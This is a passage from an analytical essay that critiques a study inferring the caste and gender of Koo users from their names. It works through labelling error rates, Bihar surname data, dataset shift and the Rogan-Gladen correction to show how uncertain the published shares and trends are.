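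Women's share fell from 20.2% among the oldest accounts to 12.7% among the newest. Vahini and colleagues describe a continuous decline in the main text, but in the appendix they write that female representation was higher at the latest point than at the oldest. The appendix statement must be a slip, because the main text and the tables agree. The decline is hard to interpret because the oldest accounts date from when Koo was small and mostly Kannada-speaking, and the newest from when it was national and Hindi was its largest language. Nobody has checked whether the model recognises women's names equally well in both groups.

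Using monthly figures, they report that Koo's users were mostly upper-caste at first and that this "quickly changed", with slightly more lower-caste users later. The Reserved share gives no evidence of a lasting rise, though. It was only a tenth of a percentage point higher among the newest accounts than among the oldest, and about a point lower across the whole network than in either group.

Their results for the engineering exam, reported as each group's median percentile, contain a similar muddle. They write that women were doing better than men in the later years and that Reserved candidates were not catching up. But women's median was 50.7 in 2010 and 51.0 in 2011, while the Reserved median was about 54 in both years. One of the two statements is wrong, because Reserved candidates were doing better than women if a high percentile is good, and women were slightly behind men if a low one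 is good.

These slips are easy to spot and correct. A more serious problem is that Vahini and colleagues publish no confusion matrix for caste. They give the accuracy and an F1 score, which combines a label's sensitivity with the chance that the label is right. Neither gives the sensitivity and specificity separately. The Reserved share they report, 14.2%, is about half the model's error rate of 28%, so it could be far off if most of the errors ran in one direction.

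### Voice

Vahini and colleagues then compared the groups' voice (followers multiplied by posts) and found what they call "a striking inequality". Men had 3.59 times as much voice as women, and General users had 10.47 times as much as Reserved users.

The ratio of 3.59 to 1 means that women had 1 / 4.59 = 21.8% of all voice, but they held only 14.1% of the accounts. Reserved users had 1 / 11.47 = 8.7% of the voice and 14.2% of the accounts. If the labels are right, women therefore had about 1.7 times as much voice per account as men, while Reserved users had a little under 60% as much as General users.

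Vahini and colleagues found a larger share of women among the 1% of users with the most followers than among the 1% with the fewest. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that, among users who stated their gender, women had 633 followers on average and men had 117. Vahini and colleagues suggest that women may have "closed coteries of followership". If that means women following one another, Singh and colleagues' figures are evidence against it, since 92% of women's followers were men.

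A few accounts can largely determine such averages. About 90% of Koo's users had fewer than a hundred followers, while a handful had around a million, partly because Koo showed new users a list of popular accounts to follow. Some of the most prominent accounts belonged to organisations, such as the Republic news channel and Koo itself. Vahini and colleagues do not mention removing these accounts before they labelled names by caste and gender.

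The study's most quotable figure is that a random message on Koo was 37.58 times more likely to come from a General man than from a Reserved woman. This is the product of the other two ratios, 3.59 × 10.47, within rounding. Multiplying them is correct only if the ratio of men to women is the same in both caste groups, which is not true of accounts. There were 6.10 men per woman and 6.03 General users per Reserved user, which multiply to 36.8, but the table gives 73.26 / 1.56 = 47 General men for each Reserved woman. The true figure for messages could be well above or below 37.58.

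The ratio comes closer to describing a random post in a random user's feed, provided the feed shows everything from the accounts the user follows. It does not describe a random message on the network, because voice counts followers as well as posts. If a General man with 10,000 followers and a Reserved woman with 100 post equally often, they are equally likely to have written a random message, but he has a hundred times her voice.

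### The gender that users stated

For gender, unlike caste, there is a second source. Singh and colleagues found that 761,315 users, nearly 19% of those in their dataset, had stated a gender on their profiles. Of these, 699,083 were men, 58,996 were women and 3,236 chose "others". Women were thus 7.7% of those who answered. (Singh and colleagues print percentages that differ slightly from their own counts.)

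That is little more than half the 14.1% that Vahini and colleagues inferred from names, and either figure could be wrong. Women may have been less willing to state their gender. If 14.1% of all 4.06 million users were women, then only 10% of those roughly 572,000 women stated their gender, compared with 20% of men. That gap is plausible, because a woman who identifies herself on the site may attract unwanted attention. But the model may also have labelled some men as women, and when most users are men, even a low error rate can noticeably inflate the count of women. The two figures also cover different people, because many of those who stated a gender may not have had a "valid" name. By either figure, women were badly underrepresented, with a representation ratio of 0.28 based on names and 0.15 based on stated gender.

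Vahini and colleagues could have tested the gender model directly by running it on the names of users who had stated a gender and comparing its output with what those users stated. The 2021 profiles contained the necessary data, but they report no such test. The later dataset from Mekacher and colleagues would not help, because its user file has account handles and profile descriptions but no field for gender. Koo has closed, so only someone who still has the 2021 profiles could run the test.

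## Which users are mislabelled, and which cannot be labelled?

Vahini and colleagues did not report which users their caste model tended to mislabel, and since Koo has closed, nobody can now ask those users their caste. The best evidence on whom such errors affect in India comes from Bihar, where Bhupatiraju and colleagues compared surnames with the castes that the heads of 22.4 million households had stated in the 2011 Socio-Economic and Caste Census.

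### Caste-neutral names in Bihar

Many people in Bihar use a caste-neutral surname at school, at work and with officials, and keep a traditional one for private life or for claiming certain state benefits. Bhupatiraju and colleagues call this name doubling and describe it as particularly common in vulnerable communities. Neutral names seem to have spread fairly recently. The researchers found only 65 people with names such as Kumar or Sinha among more than 100,000 names in British Indian army records for 1912. Today 19% of Bihar's senior government employees have the surname Kumar, as do 7% of its registered farmers.

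Bhupatiraju and colleagues counted a surname as caste-neutral if at least 15% of its bearers stated a different category from the rest. By this test, about 23% of households had a caste-neutral name. But the census data group OBCs and the General category together as "other", so the test misses names, such as Singh, that upper castes and OBCs share but SCs rarely use. For a model that must separate General from Reserved users, like the one applied to Koo, the share of ambiguous names is probably higher than 23%.

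The census gives each surname a weight for each category. Trivedi's weight is all on "other", so a household with that name is almost certainly not SC. Kumar is about 88% "other", 12% SC and 1% ST. Classify and count would therefore label every Kumar "other" and miss those who are SC, as it did with Lal. Bhupatiraju and colleagues instead drew each person's label at random in these proportions. On average this gives the same totals as summing the probabilities, but a Kumar labelled SC is no more likely to be SC than any other Kumar.

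The 12% is lower than the SC share of Bihar's whole population, which was 15.7% in the 2011 census and 19.7% in a more recent count that the researchers cite. A Kumar is therefore a little less likely to be SC than the average Bihari, even though Bhupatiraju and colleagues describe Kumar as a name that people generally adopt to conceal SC or OBC status. This makes sense, because a name can conceal that someone is Dalit only if many non-Dalits have it too. The researchers also quote a blogger from Bihar who never used the family name Shahi, and whose classmates also left out theirs unless they were Bengalis, Marwaris or Muslims, so a missing surname was weak evidence of caste at that school.

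Neutral names are more common in official settings than among Bihar's households. Bhupatiraju and colleagues listed 16 such names, partly from local knowledge, and found them among half of the petitioners at the Patna High Court and 53% of its judges. The list includes Singh and Mishra, which the 15% test alone would leave out. Petitioners in and around Patna, the state's largest city, were the most likely to have neutral names, and those in the rural north and east were the least likely. These names would probably be more common on a social network whose users are mostly urban and educated than among Bihar's households.

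Bihar also has very few surnames for its size. The ten most common account for 59% of registered farmers, whereas the ten most common in London in 1541 covered less than 8% of people. A model that mislabels one of Bihar's most common surnames can mislabel a noticeable fraction of the state's population.

### How discrimination produces the error

Suppose a Dalit engineer called Ramesh Paswan gets no replies to his job applications, starts calling himself Ramesh Kumar, and later joins a social network under that name. A method based on the Bihar weights labels him "other", and he is missing from the SC count because of the disadvantage that the researcher wants to study.

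Name changes make trends in the estimated SC share hard to interpret. Even if no Dalit joins or leaves the network, the share falls if discrimination gets worse and more Dalits adopt neutral names, and rises if Dalits become more confident and put their caste names back on their profiles. Comparisons between networks have the same problem, because the same man may call himself Ramesh Kumar on a professional network and Ramesh Paswan in a group chat with his cousins.

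For Koo, the direction of the error is less certain. The model learned only the majority label for each neutral name, so the direction depends on which group was the majority among the engineering candidates with that name. Nobody has published which group that was for Kumar or Singh. But more than half of the candidates were General, while upper castes are only about 15–20% of Bihar's population, so the model probably learned to label many shared names as General.

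Hiding one's caste is also easier on a network than in official records. To change their name formally, an Indian must sign an affidavit, publish the change in two newspapers and notify the government gazette, and even then their old educational documents stay the same. Singh and colleagues note that Koo users just chose a display name when they signed up. Some people who appear in examination records under a caste surname will therefore have used a different name online, and a test on examination names cannot detect the resulting errors.

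### Region, religion and women's names

A model can also mislabel a name because it was trained on people from elsewhere. Vahini and colleagues list some names whose gender both their models and the best commercial service got wrong. One is Embha Lyngdoh, a man whose surname is common in the northeastern state of Meghalaya. Many people in the northeast belong to Scheduled Tribes, so gender errors there partly affect a group that the caste model must also identify. Dasanaike compared Bihar and Rajasthan and found that caste is harder to infer in some states than in others.

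Muslim names are easy to recognise. Bhupatiraju and colleagues trained a model on surnames from court cases under Hindu marriage law and a law on Muslim women's rights after divorce. It identified religion with about 91% accuracy, using patterns such as the greater frequency of the letters z and q in Muslim names. But religion does not determine caste category, since some Muslim communities are on the OBC lists and others are General. Bhupatiraju and colleagues left Muslims out of their analysis of caste in court. Vahini and colleagues report no such exclusion for Koo, so Muslim users there presumably received a Reserved or General label like everyone else.

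Christians and Buddhists were too rare in the court records for the Bihar model to learn their names, so it placed them in a residual group. Some people adopt names associated with another religion. The film star Dilip Kumar was born Muhammad Yusuf Khan, and a model given only his screen name would probably have classified him as Hindu.

Many women's names include a father's, husband's or family name, which can make their gender harder to infer. Commercial gender services often failed on names like Avunuri Aruna, in which the woman's own name comes second, while Vahini and colleagues' models did much better.

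The second problem is that caste labels are probably less reliable for women than for men in Bihar. Many women there use Kumari or Devi where a man might have a caste surname, and both names are on Bhupatiraju and colleagues' list of neutral names. For example, a brother and sister might be called Sunil Paswan and Sunita Kumari. Her name shows her gender but, unlike his, not her caste. If the same problem exists in other Hindi-speaking states, the least reliable figure for Koo is the share of Reserved women, which is only 1.56%.

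Spelling also affects which users can be labelled. Bhupatiraju and colleagues had to group together Chaudhary, Chowdhury, Choudhary, Chaudhry and several other spellings of one surname. A table that lists each spelling separately may have plenty of data on common spellings and none on rare ones.

### Accounts without a usable name

The results presumably leave out the 57% of Koo accounts without a "valid" name, though they do include mislabelled users. The published shares therefore describe the whole network only if the omitted users had the same caste and gender makeup as the rest.

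Unlabelled accounts could cause a large error. Labelled accounts were 43.4% of the total, and 14.2% of them were Reserved, which is 6.2% of all accounts. The overall Reserved share would therefore be 6.2% if none of the unlabelled accounts belonged to Reserved users, and 62.8% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but a Reserved share of 30% among the unlabelled accounts is, and it would make the overall share about 23%. These figures assume that every label is correct, so they show the effect of missing names alone.

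The missing users probably differ from the labelled ones. Koo encouraged people to write in their own language and helped them type in Indian scripts. If "valid" meant written in Latin letters, the labelled sample would lean towards users comfortable with English, who in India tend to be better educated and more often upper-caste. People who use a single name may be poor, may come from a region where surnames are unusual, or may have dropped a caste surname on principle. A woman who fears harassment might choose a pseudonym. These factors would make women or Reserved users more common among the missing accounts, but those accounts would also include shops, temples and joke accounts, and nobody has measured the share of each.

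American data give a better idea of how people whose names are missing from a list can differ from the whole population. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Census Bureau's surname list covers about 90% of the population. People whose surnames are too rare for the list are 8.2% Asian, compared with 5.0% of the whole population, and 8.8% Black, compared with 12.4%. Leaving them out would slightly reduce the Asian share and increase the Black share.

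Filling the gaps with national averages can make the estimates less accurate. Kozlowski and colleagues studied 1.6 million American scientific authors, of whom 24.5% were Asian by their estimate. Counting each author with an unlisted surname as 5.0% Asian, the national share, would have made the total too low. They recommend using the average for authors with listed surnames instead. That leaves the estimated shares unchanged, so it is right only if the unlisted authors resemble the listed ones. For Koo, it would give the published figures again.

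### Tests against self-reported gender and race

No study has compared the self-reported caste and gender of a large sample of Indian social network users with labels inferred from their names. The best tests of this kind come from other countries, mostly the United States.

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals. They compared the gender and race that 19,924 authors stated with the output of eight tools, four for gender and four for race. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of authors overall, but 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It misgendered 43% of Chinese women, compared with 13% of Chinese men.

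Gender is hard to infer from Chinese names mainly because they are written in Latin letters. The man's name 张伟 and the woman's name 张薇 both become Zhang Wei, so no model can tell them apart. Lockhart and colleagues found much lower error rates for Indian authors than for Chinese ones, so Indian names probably lose less information about gender when romanized. But their respondents were academics who publish in English, and names common among poor or rural Indians may have been rare in the sample.

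The race tools did worse. The best one mislabelled 14% of authors, even though Lockhart and colleagues gave it credit for partly correct answers. It was wrong for fewer than 10% of White, Chinese and Korean authors, but for between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African authors. Changing surnames at marriage probably causes some of the errors for women, since 15% of the women whose race the tool got wrong had published under different surnames, compared with 7% of the men. This should matter less for caste in India, because few people there marry outside their caste.

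Error rates also varied within groups. Among Black and Indian authors, they rose with parents' education in one group and fell in the other, but the paper contradicts itself about which group was which. This is a reason to doubt that one error rate could describe all Dalits. A Dalit doctor's daughter in Patna and a Dalit labourer's son in a village may have quite different chances of having a recognisable surname.

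These errors can affect who benefits when someone acts on the labels. *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026) studied scientific papers that reported the estimated gender balance of their references, a practice meant to encourage citing women. In these papers, 30.8% of the cited names were recognisably female, compared with 23.8% in similar papers without such a statement. However, names that the software could not classify were 8.6 percentage points less common in the papers with a statement. Researchers who included one seem to have cited more women with recognisably female names, but fewer people, including women, whose names could not be classified.

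That comparison cannot prove that the statements caused the difference, so Wang and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, 1,500 people from China, South Korea, Italy and Germany chose scholars for an advertising campaign. Before making a final choice, some of them learned what percentage of their first choices were women. This raised the fraction who chose a Western woman from 7.8% to 21.4%, but had no clear effect on the fraction who chose an Eastern woman. Even among Chinese and South Korean participants, the increase went mostly to Western women. Something similar could happen with caste. If a network promoted posts by users it had labelled Dalit, it would help Dalits with well-known Dalit surnames but not those who go by Kumar.

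### Stricter cut-offs

A researcher might label a user only if the model gives that label at least a 90% probability, and drop everyone else. This makes the remaining labels more accurate but skews the sample of users.

Kozlowski and colleagues tested cut-offs on American surnames. With a 90% cut-off, Rodriguez counts as Hispanic and Washington as Black, while Lee gets no label because 44% of its bearers are Asian, 37% White and 17% Black. Such a rule affects Black Americans most. Because of slavery, many have the same surnames as White Americans, who are more numerous, so a shared surname usually has more White bearers than Black ones. In the census data, surname cut-offs underestimated the Black share and overestimated the White share at every level. For the scientific authors, every method that used a 90% cut-off gave a much lower Black share than adding up the authors' probabilities of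 being Black did. That sum is also an estimate, since the authors never stated their race.

Abdelhalim, Shuman and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Smart Fare Card Data*, faced the same choice for gender. They wanted to compare how men and women use public transport in Washington, D.C., and inferred passengers' gender from the first names on their fare cards. A survey of several thousand cardholders allowed them to check the method. It was right for 94% of them, with these error rates:

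| Self-reported race | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| Black | 10.5% | 6.6% |
| Asian | 14.6% | 6.4% |
| Other | 5.2% | 4.5% |

The figure for Asian women is rough because it is based on only 130 people. But women had higher error rates than men in every row, and the model was less confident about women's names and about Black and Asian names. A 90% confidence cut-off would have improved accuracy but disproportionately removed women and passengers of colour. Abdelhalim and colleagues therefore kept everyone and gave each passenger the more probable gender.

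In Bihar, a 90% cut-off would exclude every Kumar, because only 88% of people with that name are "other". It would keep the Trivedis, but among SCs only those with distinctive surnames. The sample would therefore be limited to people who had not hidden their caste.

Another option is to use more information for the difficult names. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2025), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, labelled the gender of 5,670 American computer scientists. Their name tool made more mistakes with East Asian names, so they required 85% confidence for those and 75% for the rest. When the tool's confidence was too low, student assistants judged the person's gender after looking at their photograph. The combined labels agreed with self-reported gender for 98% of the 811 people they could check. Photographs would not help much with caste, because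 they rarely reveal it.

### Non-binary users

A tool that can label people only "male" or "female" mislabels every non-binary person. Lockhart and colleagues had 139 non-binary authors in their sample, and genderize.io mislabelled all of them. It also misgendered 57% of transgender authors, but 92% of those errors involved people who were both transgender and non-binary. It misgendered 8% of transgender men.

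The Koo users who chose "others" as their gender were only 0.4% of those who stated one, but they had 283 followers on average, more than twice the average for men. Vahini and colleagues' model would have labelled each of them male or female if their name was valid, and counted their followers and posts towards that group. These users are too few to affect the shares of men and women much, but the method always puts the non-binary share at zero. Better training data would not change that, because people of any gender can have a neutral name like Kiran, so a network can count non-binary users only by asking users their gender.

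### Can a name measure identity?

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, argue that researchers should not use names to infer who people are, even to study fairness. Among other things, they argue that nobody can know the error rate without asking people, and that an error rate from one population does not apply to another. They write that such results "should not be taken seriously" unless they are checked against self-reported data from the population under study. Lockhart and colleagues' figures, for example, come mostly from academics in the United States, so they would be of little use for estimating errors in a system whose users are mainly in India.

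They also object both to giving an ambiguous name its majority label, which biases the count, and to dropping it, which skews the sample.

Another objection is that a person's own identity, their upbringing and how strangers see them can all differ, and a name may be good evidence of one but poor evidence of another. Gautam and colleagues accept using names to study how strangers perceive people, but reject using them to count the women or Black people in a group.

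Lockhart and colleagues share many of these concerns but draw a milder conclusion. They list refusal as one option and also advise researchers to prefer group totals over individual labels. Individual errors can partly cancel out in a total, as they did when Chasalow and colleagues averaged the probabilities for Florida's voters.

This is a good answer to the claim that we can never learn about groups from names, but we still need self-reported data. The Florida voters had stated their race, which is the only reason we know the estimates were close. Koo had no such data on caste, so Gautam and colleagues' first argument applies fully to the Reserved share.

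Their argument about identity is weaker for caste than for gender. They quote advice that a name is evidence about the people who gave it, not the person who bears it. Parents choose a name before they can know their child's gender identity, but they know the child's caste, because it is normally their own. An inherited surname is therefore reasonable evidence of the caste a person was born into, if it is distinctive and neither the person nor their parents changed it to hide that caste.

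## How do labelling errors change the estimated share?

Labelling errors cancel out in a count only if the method wrongly adds as many people to a group as it misses. Whether it does depends on the size of the group as well as the quality of the method. If men outnumber women nine to one, mislabelling a few per cent of the men can add more people to the count of women than missing a quarter of the women removes.

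### The formula and its inverse

The people a method labels as members of a group include real members whom it recognises and non-members whom it labels by mistake. If p is the group's true share, classify and count therefore gives

observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

In the earlier example of ten users, half were Reserved, the sensitivity was 60% and the specificity was 80%. The formula gives an observed share of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which matches the four users labelled Reserved and is below the true share of 0.5. If the same method labels a network where only 10% of users are Reserved, the observed share is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24, more than twice the true share. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when a third of users are Reserved. The method overcounts Reserved users when their true share is below a third and undercounts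 them when it is above.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the fraction of positive tests is a bad estimate and gave the adjustment, which is the formula above solved for p:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

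For the second network, this gives (0.24 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.4 = 10%, which is the true share.

The correction can be large even when the test is good. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a rapid HIV test taken by 225 pregnant people in East Africa, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, less than half the observed figure. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people.

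The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. A method that labels 30% of members and 30% of non-members as Reserved gives an observed share of 30% whatever the true share is, so the true share can't be recovered. The observed share must also lie between the two labelling rates. If a method labels 60% of members and 20% of non-members as Reserved, no population can produce an observed share of 15%, and the formula would give a true share below zero. Edwards and colleagues attribute such results to assumed error rates that are wrong or that come from people unlike those in the main study.

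### Women on Koo

Vahini and colleagues reported that 14.1% of Koo's users were women and 14.2% were Reserved, without correcting either figure for labelling errors. The corrections here are calculated from published numbers and are not results of the Koo study. Each correction needs a sensitivity and a specificity, but the study gives only accuracy for gender. If the model was equally good at recognising men and women, both rates equal the accuracy.

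Among the Koo users who stated that they were male or female, 7.8% were women. Suppose that was the true share, and that the gender model was right for 92.5% of women and 92.5% of men, its accuracy on the electoral rolls. Then the model would label as women

0.078 × 0.925 + 0.922 × 0.075 = 0.072 + 0.069 = 14.1%

of users, which is the share the study reported. The model would have found nearly all the women and still almost doubled their share, because 7.5% of the men is about as many people as 92.5% of the women. Of the roughly 248,000 accounts it labelled as women's, about 122,000 would belong to men.

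Labelling errors alone could therefore explain why the name-based figure is nearly twice the stated one, but it is much less certain that they did. The corrected share matches the stated one only with the lowest of the three accuracies that the study reports for tests on names from the same source as the training data. The corrected share is 11.0% with the 96.0% accuracy from the engineering exam records, and 11.9% with the 97.1% accuracy from the school results.

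The 7.8% is also a doubtful benchmark, because people who state their gender are a selected group. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem on hiring platforms, where developers learn the demographics of only those candidates who volunteer them. On Koo, this selection and the model's errors may both have contributed to the gap. If the true share of women was 11%, about 13% of women and 19% of men would have stated their gender, and the model's errors would have added three points to the name-based figure.

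All three corrected figures are below 14.1%. If the true share lies within their range, women's representation ratio was between 0.15 and 0.24, compared with 0.28 before correction. The correction would raise the share only if the model missed more women than the number of men it labelled as women. There were about six men for every woman, so its error rate would have to be about six times as high for women as for men. For example, if it labelled 1% of men as women, it would have to miss more than 6% of women.

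### Reserved users on Koo

The caste model was right for about 72% of the test names. If that was both its sensitivity and its specificity on Koo, the corrected Reserved share is

(0.142 + 0.72 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.72 − 1) = −0.138 / 0.44 = −31%

A negative share is impossible. The estimate falls below zero because a model with a specificity of 72% would have labelled 28% of users Reserved even if Koo had no Reserved users, which is about twice the 14.2% the study found. Unless the model did worse than chance, it mislabelled at most 14.2% of Koo's General users, so its specificity there was at least 85.8%.

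One possible explanation is that the errors were lopsided, with the model labelling General names correctly much more often than Reserved ones. Accuracy leaves plenty of room for this. The engineering candidates were 44.5% Reserved, so if the test names had the same mix,

0.719 = 0.445 × sensitivity + 0.555 × specificity

Many pairs of sensitivity and specificity satisfy this equation. At one extreme, specificity is 100% and sensitivity is 37%, so the true Reserved share on Koo is 0.142 / 0.37, or about 39%. At the other, specificity is 85.8%, sensitivity is 55%, and every Reserved label is a mistake, so the true share is zero. Accuracy alone is therefore compatible with any Reserved share from 0 to about 39%.

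The study also reports an F1 score of 71.6% for the caste model. Researchers compute F1 for one label or average it over both, with or without weighting by group size, and Vahini and colleagues do not say which version they used. Combined with the accuracy and the 44.5%, each version gives one or two possible values for the fraction of General names that the model mislabelled. Across all versions, these values lie between 19% and 45%.

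This rules out the whole range from 0 to 39%. Even the lowest value, 19%, is more than the 14.2% of Koo users who got a Reserved label, so the formula again gives a negative share, about −12%. The conclusion is the same if the test names were 40% or 50% Reserved. Lopsided errors on the exam names can't explain the Koo figure, so the error rates on Koo must have been different.

One likely reason is that the test counted distinct names rather than people. The model probably labelled many of the most popular shared names General. If so, it gave General labels to a much larger fraction of people than of names, and its specificity would be higher for people than for names, and its sensitivity lower. A low sensitivity would mean that Koo had more Reserved users than the study reported.

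Nobody knows the actual rates. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values in such cases and leaving out those that give impossible results. For Koo's 14.2%, the corrected Reserved share would be:

| Specificity on Koo | Sensitivity 30% | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 11% | 7% |
| 95% | 37% | 20% | 14% |
| 98% | 44% | 25% | 18% |

The published figure appears in the table only once, for a model with 95% specificity and 70% sensitivity. The corrected share depends heavily on the assumptions. At 50% sensitivity, raising the specificity from 95% to 98% adds five percentage points to the share.

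The claim that Reserved users were underrepresented is safer than the estimate of their share. In Bihar, for example, upper castes are only 15–20% of the population, so on a network that drew its users from there, even a Reserved share of 44% would probably be well below their share of the population. But the published results are consistent with a share of either 7% or 44%, and those would be very different networks.

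### When the mix of groups changes

A trained model also tends to reproduce the mix of groups in its training data. Suppose 2% of Reserved people and 1% of General people have a certain surname. If the training data covers 10,000 engineering candidates, 44.5% of them Reserved, about 89 Reserved and 56 General candidates would have the surname. Because 62% of these people are Reserved, the model labels the surname Reserved. On a network where only 10% of users are Reserved, 10,000 users would include 20 Reserved and 90 General people with the surname. The model labels all of them Reserved, which is wrong for 82% of them.

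Labelling errors make the estimated Reserved share too high on networks with few Reserved users and too low on networks with many. The share is too low when many Reserved users have names that are more common among General people, because the model labels them General. For example, a model that correctly labels 68.5% of Reserved people and 74.6% of General people would fit the published accuracy and F1 score, though other combinations would too. Its estimate of the Reserved share of the exam candidates would be almost exactly right, because its two kinds of error balance at that mix. The estimate would be 30% on a network that was 10% Reserved, and 60% on one that was 80% Reserved. Summing probabilities has the same weakness, as Chang and colleagues found when census proportions gave too high a White share for their Myspace sample.

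Forman proved in 2008 that classifying each item and counting the labels, a method called "classify and count", is biased whenever a group's share in the new population differs from its share in the training data, according to *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), which applies the idea to road accident records. He also showed that a share can be recovered reliably even when many individual labels are wrong, if the error rates are known. A caste model that is 72% accurate could therefore still give a good estimate for a network if someone had measured the model's error rates on that network's users.

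González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, measured how quickly the bias grows. They trained models on 5,000 Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative ones, then estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. By choosing which reviews to include, they could give the training data and the samples any mix they liked. The average error of classify and count, in percentage points, was:

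| Difference between training share and true share | Average error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 16.7 |

Averaging the model's probabilities did hardly any better when the difference in mix was 50 points, with an error of 16.0. Castes are much harder to classify than Amazon reviews, so a caste model would probably have larger errors at the same difference in mix.

A researcher can also change the count without retraining the model, by raising or lowering the probability a case needs to get the label. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested this on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, where experts had marked appeals to values such as security and achievement. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the classifier found 39% too few appeals. With the cut-off that gave the best F1 score, it found 28% too many.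 When the cut-offs were chosen so that the classifier labelled each value as often as the experts had, its total was within 1% of theirs and the F1 score was practically the same, so a good F1 score is little evidence of an accurate count.

### When the names within a group change

If the engineering candidates and Koo's users differed only in the share who are Reserved, the correction would work. A Reserved user would be as likely to have a recognisable name as a Reserved candidate, so the sensitivity would be the same, as would the specificity. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021), which studies audits where people's sex or race is unknown, likewise gives this as a condition under which standard corrections should be unbiased.

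If the error rates had stayed the same, the observed Reserved share on Koo would have been at least 19%, whatever the mix of users. It was 14.2%, so the error rates must have changed. The cause could be the weight of popular names, as described above, or the names themselves. The candidates sat a national exam between 2009 and 2011, whereas Koo's users joined in 2020 and 2021, many of them because BJP ministers had promoted the site. Jaenich and colleagues describe a similar effect in searches for job candidates. The people a search returns were selected for their relevance to the job, so even within one demographic group they differ from the people on whom the developers measured the error rates.

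The Reserved category is especially prone to this because it combines communities with very different names. Suppose a model recognises 80% of SC people and 40% of OBC people. If Reserved exam candidates are half SC and half OBC, the model's sensitivity for the whole category is 60%. If Reserved users on a network are one-tenth SC and nine-tenths OBC, it is 44%, even though the model recognises each community as well as before. González and colleagues describe the same problem for ecologists who count plankton from photographs and combine many species into a few classes, where the error rate for a class changes when one of its species multiplies.

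To test changes of this kind, they kept the share of positive reviews at 50% in both the training data and the samples, and varied only the products. When both had the same mix of products, the average error of classify and count was 1.4 points. When the model was trained on electronics reviews and applied to book reviews, the error was 10.7 points. Correcting for the measured error rates raised the error to 14.7 points, because those rates came from electronics reviews and did not apply to books. They conclude that no general method can reliably tell which kind of change has occurred.

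The error can also vary by language. The cut-offs that brought Yeste and Rosso's overall total to within 1% gave totals for single languages that were off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%. Part of this may reflect differences in how the experts labelled, since a different team marked each language. A caste model that gives the right total for India could be just as far off for Tamil or Bengali users.

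The meaning of the labels can change too. If a community joined the central OBC list after 2011, its members would be labelled General in the training data but would be Reserved by the time they opened Koo accounts. González and colleagues know of no method that corrects for such a change. A model needs new labelled examples to learn the new categories.

### Changes over time

Errors that stay constant do not simply cancel out when a researcher compares two dates. If the true share goes from p₁ to p₂, the term for mislabelled non-members drops out only in part, and subtracting one observed share from the other leaves

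observed change = true change × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the labels have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%, a real rise of 10 percentage points in a group's share appears as a rise of 4 points in the estimate. This multiplier of 0.4 gets closer to 1 as sensitivity and specificity improve.

On Koo, the labelled share of women fell from 20.2% among the oldest accounts to 12.7% among the newest. With both rates at 92.5%, the multiplier is 0.85, and the corrected share falls from 15.0% to 6.1%, a drop of 8.8 points rather than 7.5. In relative terms, the observed share fell by a little over a third and the corrected share by almost three-fifths. The uncorrected figures understate the relative decline because mislabelled men add about the same number of points to the women's share in the oldest and newest accounts, and those points make up more of the smaller share.

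All this assumes that the error rates stayed the same. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of epidemic monitoring, makes the same assumption when it applies Rogan and Gladen's correction to weekly test results. The assumption is reasonable for a laboratory test that doesn't change from week to week, but much less reasonable for Koo, whose early users mostly spoke Kannada and whose later users more often spoke Hindi.

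A change in the error rates could have produced the whole decline. Suppose 10% of users were women throughout, and the model always labelled 90% of them correctly. If it mislabelled 12.5% of the men among the oldest accounts and 4.1% among the newest, the estimated share of women would have fallen from 20.2% to 12.7%. That gap in error rates is large but possible. The electoral rolls used for training did not include Karnataka, where most Kannada speakers live, and some of the gender models lost almost 20 points of accuracy when tested on names from other regions. Anyone who still has Singh and colleagues' profiles, which include joining dates and some users' stated gender, could check whether the decline also appears in the stated genders, though women's willingness to state their gender may also have changed.

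For caste, the labelled Reserved share was only 0.1 percentage points higher among the newest accounts than among the oldest. If the labelling error rates were the same for both groups, the true share was nearly the same too. For example, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, the observed difference would be 0.45 times the true difference, so the true difference would be about 0.2 points.

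But a small change in the errors could hide a real trend. If the true Reserved share is 20%, General users are 80% of the network, so mislabelling one more in every hundred of them as Reserved adds 0.8 points to the observed share. With a multiplier of 0.45, a real rise of 1.8 points would have the same effect. If specificity had improved by five points as Hindi speakers joined, the true Reserved share could have risen by about nine points without changing the observed share.

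## How do labelling errors distort comparisons between groups?

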